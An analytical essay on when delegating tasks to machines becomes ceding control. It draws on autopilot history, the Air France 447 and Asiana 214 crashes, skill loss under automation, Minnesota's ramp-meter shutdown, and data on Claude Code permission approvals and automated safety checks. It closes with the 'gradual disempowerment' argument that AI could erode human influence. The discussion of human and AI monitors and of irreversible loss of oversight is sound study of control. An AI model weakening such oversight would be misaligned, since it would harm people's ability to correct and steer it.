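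Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he thought the Axios article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

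*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. But he also thought society might need to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI too autonomously.

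The Axios report had cited several of Amodei's earlier remarks, including one from February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". This fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. His 2024 essay is closer to governance, since it describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. But he presented that as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. Mills also reports him saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He called the Axios framing uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI when they let it write code.

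Governing differs from doing a task much as setting goals differs from regulation, and this difference weakens the comparison with cars. Crash statistics measure how well a car serves safety, a goal that nearly everyone shares. No comparable statistic exists for how a society should divide its wealth, because people disagree about what would count as success. A good record at driving, or even at curing disease, is therefore weak evidence about who should settle such questions.

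But much of governing consists of tasks. Suppose a legislature asks an AI system to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, then to answer members' questions about the draft. The members still vote, so they appear to set the goal. But if none of them can still understand the budget, they fail the second check and can hardly use an override, even though they never agreed to be governed by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this. In remarks that Castro quotes, he predicts that within 5, 10 or 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

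AI development is a test case for where delegating a task becomes ceding control. The Straits Times reports that Amodei did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but that he did not specify how much autonomy would be safe. Writing code is a task, but the code Claude writes at Anthropic helps to produce the next Claude. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

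Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The executives' stated positions are close, and Altman, too, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Some critics reject the position they share. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that building machines to replace people, which nobody voted for, is incompatible with a truly democratic approach.

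Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. The fourth check suggests why the problem is hard. As tsvibt observes, people who delegate by setting criteria are usually superior to the delegate in most respects and need it for some narrow advantage, so they can correct or replace it. They would not be superior in this way to a superintelligent delegate. Mowshowitz also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that people can stay in control. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, this gives the checking to a third party, and people would then need some way to check the monitors.

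## How flying passed from pilots to autopilots

Pilots have been handing control to machines one function at a time since before the First World War. That history is now long enough to show which kinds of control have moved and what can happen when a machine suddenly returns some of it to the pilot.

### From level wings to a whole route

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands off the controls while a mechanic stood on the wing. Gyroscopes kept the aircraft level. A spinning wheel tends to keep pointing the same way when its mounting turns, so the angle between the wheel and the aircraft shows how far the aircraft has tilted. Sperry's device used that angle to move the control surfaces and correct the tilt.

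A level aircraft can still drift off course or lose height, so later autopilots added control loops for heading and altitude. In 1933 Wiley Post flew alone around the world in under eight days, with an autopilot keeping the aircraft level and on its heading while he navigated. With each new loop, pilots stopped making one kind of correction and instead chose the value the autopilot should hold.

A flight management system supplies many of those set points itself. The crew enters the route as a list of points, and the computer works out headings, heights and speeds and passes them to the autopilot. It also trades time against fuel using the cost index, which is roughly the cost of a minute of flying divided by the price of a kilogram of fuel. If a minute costs the airline $30 and a kilogram of fuel costs $1, the cost index is 30, and the computer will burn up to 30 extra kilograms to save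 a minute.

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes how this worked on an Airbus A330. The flight management system calculated a recommended maximum flight level, which left margins for climb performance and turbulence, and an optimum level based on the wind and the cost index. The crew wanted to climb out of a cloud layer, but warm air had lowered the recommended maximum, so they stayed at about 35,000 feet. Later they selected a heading 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and a slightly lower speed.

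The same aircraft had a flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that showed how to move the nose and wings to follow the calculated path. A pilot who follows the bars by hand does the job of the autopilot's servo, moving the controls to make the correction the machine has computed.

To land automatically, an autopilot also uses two radio beams sent from the ground, one marking the runway's centerline and the other a descent path of about 3 degrees. It treats any distance from either beam as an error. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the height above the runway, and the autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965. The technique is most useful in fog, when pilots may not see the runway until the last seconds.

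| Stage | What the machine senses | What it decides | What pilots still set | How pilots can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopic stabilizer | Tilt | Control movements that level the aircraft | Course, height and speed | Disconnect it |
| Altitude and heading hold | Air pressure and heading | Control movements that hold both | The height and heading | Disconnect it or enter a new target |
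| Flight management system | Position, speed, fuel and wind | Headings, heights and speeds along the route | The route and the cost index | Select a heading, height or speed directly |
| Automatic landing | Radio beams and height above the runway | The descent and touchdown | The runway, and whether to land | Disconnect it or climb away |

### Limits on what a pilot can command

On older aircraft, a pilot who disconnected the autopilot could move the control surfaces directly. On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. Pulling the stick back normally commands a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. So the pilot sets targets for feedback loops even when flying by hand.

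The computers also keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. One limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls. In simplified form, the protection works like this:

**angle of attack reached = the smaller of the angle the pilot asks for and the limit**

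Suppose an aircraft's angle of attack is limited to 10 degrees, and the pilot's pull on the stick would otherwise raise it to 15, where the wing would stall. The aircraft holds the angle at 10. According to the BEA, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the engines cannot keep it level at that angle, it descends.

The flight computer only compares the value the crew commands with the limit and uses the smaller, so it is not refusing an order as the sailor does when he objects to steering onto rocks. The crew chose the destination and can choose any maneuver within the limits. While the system is working normally, they cannot exceed those limits with the stick, because Airbus's engineers designed it that way years earlier.

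*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes delegating an operation from delegating obedience to rules. People using a hammer decide where to strike and whether to obey the rule against using it as a weapon, but a self-driving car has to follow the traffic rules itself. Envelope protection delegates obedience to the rule against stalling in much the same way.

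A crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 suggests why a limit that pilots cannot override might be useful. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a New Atlantis review of Nicholas Carr's book on automation, describes how a warning of an approaching stall disconnected a turboprop's autopilot. The captain pulled back on the control column, overpowering the stall-avoidance system that was pushing it forward. He stalled the aircraft, and 50 people died. A firm limit on the angle of attack could have prevented his pull from causing a stall.

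The argument for letting pilots exceed a limit is that rules sometimes have bad results. Fisher and colleagues give the example of driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Boeing has generally let pilots of its fly-by-wire airliners exceed such limits by using more force. Sensors can also be wrong, as they were before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and a limit based on a false reading may block the input that would save the aircraft. The A330's designers dealt with this by having the computers turn off some protections when they can no longer rely on the data.

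### Air France 447

On the evening of May 31, 2009, Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. By 2:10 a.m. Universal Time the captain was resting outside the cockpit and two copilots were in charge. The autopilot was holding the A330 at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, in slight turbulence at the top of a cloud layer.

An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, so the measured pressure fell although the aircraft had not slowed down. In an example from the BEA, ice reduces a cruising A330's indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97 and its indicated altitude by about 300 feet.

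The A330 takes three airspeed measurements, and its flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers discard both. This works when one probe is faulty, but ice can block several at once. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The designers had a good reason for this arrangement, since a control loop that receives false speeds will make the wrong corrections.

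The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague, who was reading out warning messages, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell.

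When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

Shortly before the captain returned, the copilot who was flying said, "I don't have control of the plane at all." But the BEA found that the engines responded to the crew throughout and that the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. The crew had authority and working controls but didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for about a minute at most, but no message on the crew's screens identified the disagreement between the airspeeds as the problem.

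Some of the information they did receive was misleading. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back, and by the start of the long stall warning they were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The copilot may have been following them. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to be reliable, so it went silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

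The BEA attributes the first excessive pull largely to startle, and also to a lack of practice. Neither copilot had trained in flight for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises in the simulator were at low altitude, and they expected the warning. The copilot who was flying may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. That is true in normal law but not in alternate law, so he may have been less prepared to fly without a protection that almost always works.

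When investigators reviewed earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, they found that other crews had also tended not to apply the emergency maneuver, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Those flights did not end in disaster, so the two pilots' inputs clearly contributed to this crash, but their poor performance does not fully explain it. The investigators concluded that the safety model had relied on any crew being able to steady the aircraft first and then find the right procedure.

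The handover came at a bad moment partly because an autopilot disconnects when conditions exceed what it can handle, and those conditions are often hard for people as well. The pilots who take over have usually been watching a calm flight and have had little recent practice flying by hand.

The BEA does not assign blame, and the courts took 17 years to do so. A lower court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026), but a Paris appeals court convicted both in May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and said it would appeal. Neither company could have moved the elevator that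 night, so the verdict has to rest on what they did or failed to do beforehand.

### Asiana 214 and mode confusion

An autopilot's mode determines which target it aims for and how. Pilots who are mistaken about the mode can misjudge what the aircraft will do, even when every part of it is working. This is called mode confusion, and it contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco on July 6, 2013.

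The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reconstructs the approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was still 3,000 feet, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, and the aircraft was already below it, so the automation started a climb.

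The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. The aircraft passed 500 feet at its proper approach speed of 137 knots, but with the engines at idle it kept slowing. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that it was at 90 feet and 110 knots by the time the instructor pilot called out "speed" and added power. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

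The automation's settings did not match the crew's intentions on two occasions. At first the crew wanted to descend to the runway while the autopilot was set for 3,000 feet. The pilots could feel and see that mismatch, and they corrected it within seconds. After that they expected the autothrottle to hold 137 knots when it had no speed target. This second mismatch was harder to notice because the thrust levers stayed where they were, as they also do when an autothrottle has no correction to make.

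If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode, which could have restored speed control. The pilots switched them, but never had both off at once. The NTSB notes that the 777's manuals did not mention the practice of switching the flight directors off and on again.

Asiana argued that the designers should have made the autothrottle maintain a safe speed in that mode, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a broadcaster's report on the findings. The NTSB gave the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed as the probable cause, but listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it among the contributing factors. These judgments are compatible, because the pilots could have read the speed on their displays at any time, but forgetting to look is more dangerous when a mode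 quietly stops controlling speed near the ground. Asiana's policy of using automation as much as possible had also given the pilots less practice at flying such an approach by hand.

### Landing when no pilot can

Emergency landing systems take over when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft. The best known is Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Once activated, it selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). On one recently certified model, passengers can start it from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

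This system decides more than earlier ones did because it chooses where to land, based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length. Its larger goal, to get the aircraft safely onto a runway, comes from its designers and from whoever presses the button. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off, but if the only pilot is unconscious, the passengers have nobody to hand the aircraft back to and have ceded control for the rest of the flight.

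Autoland's first real emergency differed from the one this design suggests. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically. Early reports suggested that a pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator's statement in AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over*, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to let the system continue. It landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, their original destination.

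So the pilots delegated that landing rather than ceding control of it. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that this was still the only recorded activation in real use. One success is encouraging but is weak evidence of the success rate, since a system that failed 30% of the time would still probably succeed on its first attempt. Most of the evidence that Autoland is reliable has to come from testing.

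Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy, which is how little a person must still do, from its scope, which is how much of the work the system covers. Emergency Autoland has a very high level of autonomy but a narrow scope. A passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard would need a high level of autonomy over a much wider scope.

### Air taxis with no pilot aboard

Companies are developing electric air taxis that take off vertically, and some may eventually carry passengers without a pilot. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong asks what authority such aircraft should have. Suppose an air taxi with poor communications is flying over a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The decision about how to respond might belong to the onboard software,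 a remote operator or air traffic control. Yi distinguishes being able to make that decision from being permitted to make it.

Yi proposes sorting decisions in advance into those the software may make, those that need a person's confirmation, and emergency decisions it may make alone, subject to later human review. Yi also wants the software to record what information it had and which alternatives it considered. Yi adds that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or means to control the outcome.

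Sorting the decisions leaves open what counts as the safest choice. Suppose an air taxi with four passengers has two ways to divert. Over 10,000 such emergencies, the first would kill four passengers and nobody on the ground, while the second would kill one passenger and four people on the ground. The first is safer under a rule that minimizes all deaths, and the second is safer under a rule that minimizes passenger deaths. Software can apply either rule in a fraction of a second, but someone has to choose the rule, preferably before the flight.

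People in aviation have handed over far less of the goal-setting than of the regulation. Autopilots were keeping aircraft level by 1914 and on a heading by the 1930s, and on a modern airliner they do most of the steering between the climb and the final approach. People still decide where a flight goes and how much extra fuel to burn to save a minute. Engineers, rather than pilots, now set the limits on the angle of attack. A route stored in a flight management system may be an intention in a very thin sense, but the crew supplied the plan. Emergency Autoland generates its own plan, but it arrived decades after pilots had handed over most of the steering to devices that made no plans.

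## Why delegated control becomes hard to take back

Pilots could disconnect the first gyroscopic stabilizers, and they can disconnect an autopilot today. Each step in automating aircraft seemed reasonable at the time, and a crew could usually undo it in flight. According to the gradualist argument, a long series of such steps can still lead people to give up far more control than they would have agreed to give up all at once, with no practical way to get it back.

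Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early version of this argument, which Wiener thought people were too quick to dismiss. The novel describes a remote country that destroyed most of its machines after a professor wrote a treatise against them. The professor writes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". People build engines to serve them, then spend their working lives feeding and repairing those engines because they can no longer manage without them. He estimates that people who lost every machine, and all knowledge of how to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. He also speculates that machines may become conscious, but his argument about dependence doesn't require this, since people who need a steam engine have to keep it supplied with coal whether or not it feels anything.

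A series of small delegations becomes irreversible only if later ones make earlier ones harder to undo. If nothing else had changed, a society that automated a hundred tasks could take them back one at a time.

An organization can easily end up able to take back any one of its automated jobs but not all of them at once. Suppose an office has ten clerks with one job each, and any clerk can do one and a half jobs by working overtime. The office automates five of the jobs and lets five clerks go. The remaining five can do 7.5 jobs between them, so if the software fails they can take back any two of the automated jobs, but not all five. A manager who considered each automated job separately would correctly conclude that the office could take it back, but would be wrong to infer that it could take back all five together.

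The office could still hire and train new clerks, so how hard the change is to reverse depends on how much time and money the office has. Even Butler's Erewhonians reversed course, destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years, but the civil war over the machines halved the population. The gradualist argument therefore needs an explanation of why going back would become harder.

### Learning too late

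Wiener worried that even if people might eventually understand anything their own machines do, a machine could finish its task before anyone had worked out what it was doing, and criticism would come too late. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react. He argued that, to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines has to develop as fast as the machines' performance.

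His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A simple formula describes the problem:

**loss before stopping = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)**

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each and sells 60,000. It loses $4,000 a day on the rest, or $720,000 over 180 days. The owner could have shut the factory down in an afternoon, so almost all of the loss comes from the time it took to notice. If unsold bottles piled up ten times as fast, the owner would have to notice within 18 days to keep the loss to $720,000.

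Speed makes control hard to take back when a machine acts faster than information about its effects reaches someone who can stop it. For example, a person can easily follow how fast a factory makes bottles, but may learn too late that the bottles aren't selling.

Wiener added that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is slower. He was thinking of the progress of science, in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life and each scientist sees only a small part of the process. Gradual delegation can be similarly slow. Someone who works in an industry for thirty years may see only two or three steps toward automation, none of which looks important.

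### Losing the skill to take over

People can take a task back only if someone still knows how to do it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process tends to erode the skills people need when the automation fails. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge reported that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of how much to adjust and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore be inexperienced again, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

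Operators also lose their knowledge of how a process behaves when they don't use it. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within seconds has no time for this.

Close monitoring is an unreliable remedy because people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps less than one might expect, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

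The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge noted a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. So an automated system may have a good safety record for its first twenty years partly because of what its operators learned before it arrived, and that record may be a poor guide to the next twenty.

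Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether skills fade in this way by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time, but only two said they ever practiced with all the automation off. Their hand-flying was still mostly good. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases by hand and in 1 of 48 with the autopilot, and the researchers found no significant effect of automation in this phase of flight.

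The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the flight management computer, they had to work out where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers were looking for.

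In another test, the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, much as ice did on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 of them followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. This is plausible, but attentive pilots may simply be better pilots. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Its findings do agree with a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand skills while their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. If this pattern is general, people may overestimate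 how well they could take a task back, because the skills that last are the easiest to see.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared doctors' performance in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their centers began using AI to help detect growths. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, performed by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers.

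The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so its size is quite uncertain. Adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower after exposure to AI.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, if doctors started using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer to find. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described as a "reassuring signal". It seems that AI assistance can weaken doctors' unaided performance, but that nobody yet knows how often it does.

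Skill loss can at least be remedied. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. But that rarity also makes the training hardest to justify to whoever pays for it.

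### Dependence and competition

A task can become hard to take back even if everyone remembers how to do it, because other people have made plans that depend on the automation. Automatic altitude control allows aircraft to cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically, which gives 13 levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. If it fails on one aircraft, the pilots can fly by hand while controllers give them more room. If it failed on every aircraft, the pilots could still fly by hand, but they would need 2,000 feet between them. That would leave only seven levels, and airlines that had planned their schedules around 13 would have to delay or cancel flights.

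The growing difficulty of giving up a system is easy to miss because it doesn't affect anyone while the system works. When a system is new, people can stop using it and go back to what they did the week before. Ten years later, the old equipment may be gone and several other systems may rely on the new one. People who reviewed the system every year, but considered only whether it was still worth having, would keep concluding that it was and wouldn't notice that it was becoming harder to give up.

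Competition can prevent people from taking back control even when they could afford to do so together. Suppose two delivery companies each employ staff to approve the routes their software proposes, and each earns $10 million a year. If one company drops the approvals, it can cut its prices and earn $14 million while the other earns $4 million. If both drop them, prices fall across the market and each earns $7 million.

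| | Rival keeps approvals | Rival drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approvals | $10 million | $4 million |
| Company drops approvals | $14 million | $7 million |

A company earns more without the approvals, whatever its rival does. So both companies drop them, and both then earn less than they did at the start. Neither can restore the approvals alone without its profit falling from $7 million to $4 million. They could do so together if a law or an enforceable agreement bound them both.

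The example assumes that the staff cost more than they are worth to the company. If they prevent expensive accidents, or if customers will pay extra for a person's judgment, the company that keeps them may win. Competition therefore tends to remove human approval where it is slow and rarely changes anything. It also tends to remove approval that prevents mistakes that would mostly harm somebody else, and only this second case is clearly a problem.

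### Minnesota turns off its ramp meters

Ramp meters are traffic signals on freeway entrances that let cars on a few at a time so they merge smoothly. Minnesota's transportation department first tested them in 1969, and by 2000 it used about 430 to control access to 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Some drivers doubted that the waits at the ramps were worth it. According to streets.mn (2014), the department strongly resisted outside analysis and tried to avoid a shutdown by commissioning three university studies that would leave the meters running. The legislature ordered a shutdown anyway.

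The department turned off all the meters from October 16 to December 8, 2000. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks of traffic before the shutdown with five weeks during it, concentrating on four freeway corridors.

| Measure | Change with the meters off |
|---|---|
| Freeway traffic volume | Down 9% |
| Freeway throughput at peak times | Down 14% |
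| Freeway travel time | Up 22%, or 2.5 minutes over about nine miles |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | Almost eliminated, from 2.3 minutes |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | Up 91% |
| Peak-period crashes | Up 26%, allowing for the season |

Crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476, an increase of 82%, but part of that rise was seasonal, because the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. The usual rise between the same two periods in earlier years would have produced 377 crashes. The actual count was 26% higher than that.

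The meters saved little time on average, because the waits at the ramps almost canceled out the faster driving. Cambridge Systematics put the saving at about 25,000 hours a year for the whole region, worth $247,000. Most of the estimated $40 million in annual benefits came from more predictable journeys ($25 million) and fewer crashes ($18 million). Higher fuel consumption partly offset these gains. The meters cost about $2.6 million a year.

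So the engineers were right that the meters were worth having, but the drivers who complained had reason to. *Ramp Meters on Trial*, a separate study of two of the freeways, found that on one of them the meters helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. In Cambridge Systematics' surveys, most people wanted the department to keep the meters but change how they worked. Support for keeping them off stayed at about 20%, while support for running them the old way fell from about 20% to 10%.

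The department shortened the meters' hours, made them turn green sooner and left several on flashing yellow. Cambridge Systematics recommended a new goal of moving as much traffic as safety and public agreement on queue lengths would allow. The US Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) records that support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001. Freeway speeds also fell by 5 to 10% over that year, according to the US Department of Transportation. In March 2002 the state began to automate the meters' timing on 30% of the ramps in the study area, using detector data collected every 30 seconds to adjust for freeway conditions and ramp queues.

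People therefore took control back for eight weeks, changed the goal and then delegated more of the regulation than before. They could do this partly because the mechanisms that make delegation hard to reverse were weak. Drivers still knew how to merge without a signal, the meters already switched to flashing yellow outside rush hour, and the legislature could turn them all off at once. Drivers with the longest trips did show some signs of dependence, as they were the most likely to say that traffic had become worse and the least willing to extend the shutdown. Since meters favor long trips, they may encourage people over the decades to live farther from work. That would make turning the meters off more disruptive, but an eight-week test is too short to measure this effect.

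### Letting AI agents act without approval

Data from coding agents can show how people delegate step by step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code, which then asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

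Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not be steadily surrendering control. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that people move from approving every action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems reasonable, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention suggests that few people will watch closely for that long.

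Approving each action may not have given users much control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command per session among the permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

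In August, Anthropic made that automated check the default on several of its plans, so the agent goes ahead with any action the check doesn't block. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the difference is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test. The company also reports that business users of the automated check completed about 25% more code changes, which indicates the competitive pressure on anyone who insists on approving every step.

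Users can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke, so by the four checks of delegation they can still take the task back. But if these figures are right, manual approval would catch fewer dangerous commands than the automated check it replaced. A user who wants more control would do better to review a few important actions carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

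### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the gradualist argument to whole societies. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so because they cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot ignore them completely.
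2. AI may become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply, so these systems will need people less.
3. Competition pushes companies and states to make the replacement even if they have doubts about it.
4. As the need for people falls, so does their bargaining power. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as sometimes happens in states that live on oil.
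5. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. People who earn little have less political influence, and governments that depend on them less may do less to protect their incomes.
6. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument is strong because it does not depend on a single catastrophic mistake. It also explains why a right to vote might not be enough to restrain a government. Governments are also restrained by the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd or that workers will strike, even when neither happens. Replacing soldiers and workers with machines would remove that restraint without changing any law.

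A critic can reply that people would have AI on their side too. If everyone had an AI adviser that reliably served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize, bargain and vote. This is a good answer to the worry that people would gradually lose power without noticing. It answers step 3 less convincingly, because the two delivery companies could understand their situation perfectly and still be unable to go back alone. The advisers would also have to help people reach binding agreements, which may be possible but is much harder than giving advice.

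Another reply is that people can have influence without working. Retired people contribute little labor, yet they vote, own property and often do well in politics. If people owned the machines, they might live like prosperous retirees. This comparison shows that individuals can keep their influence without economic leverage, but not that everyone could do so at once. Today's retirees live in societies whose governments still depend on other people's work, and their property is safe because the state protects it.

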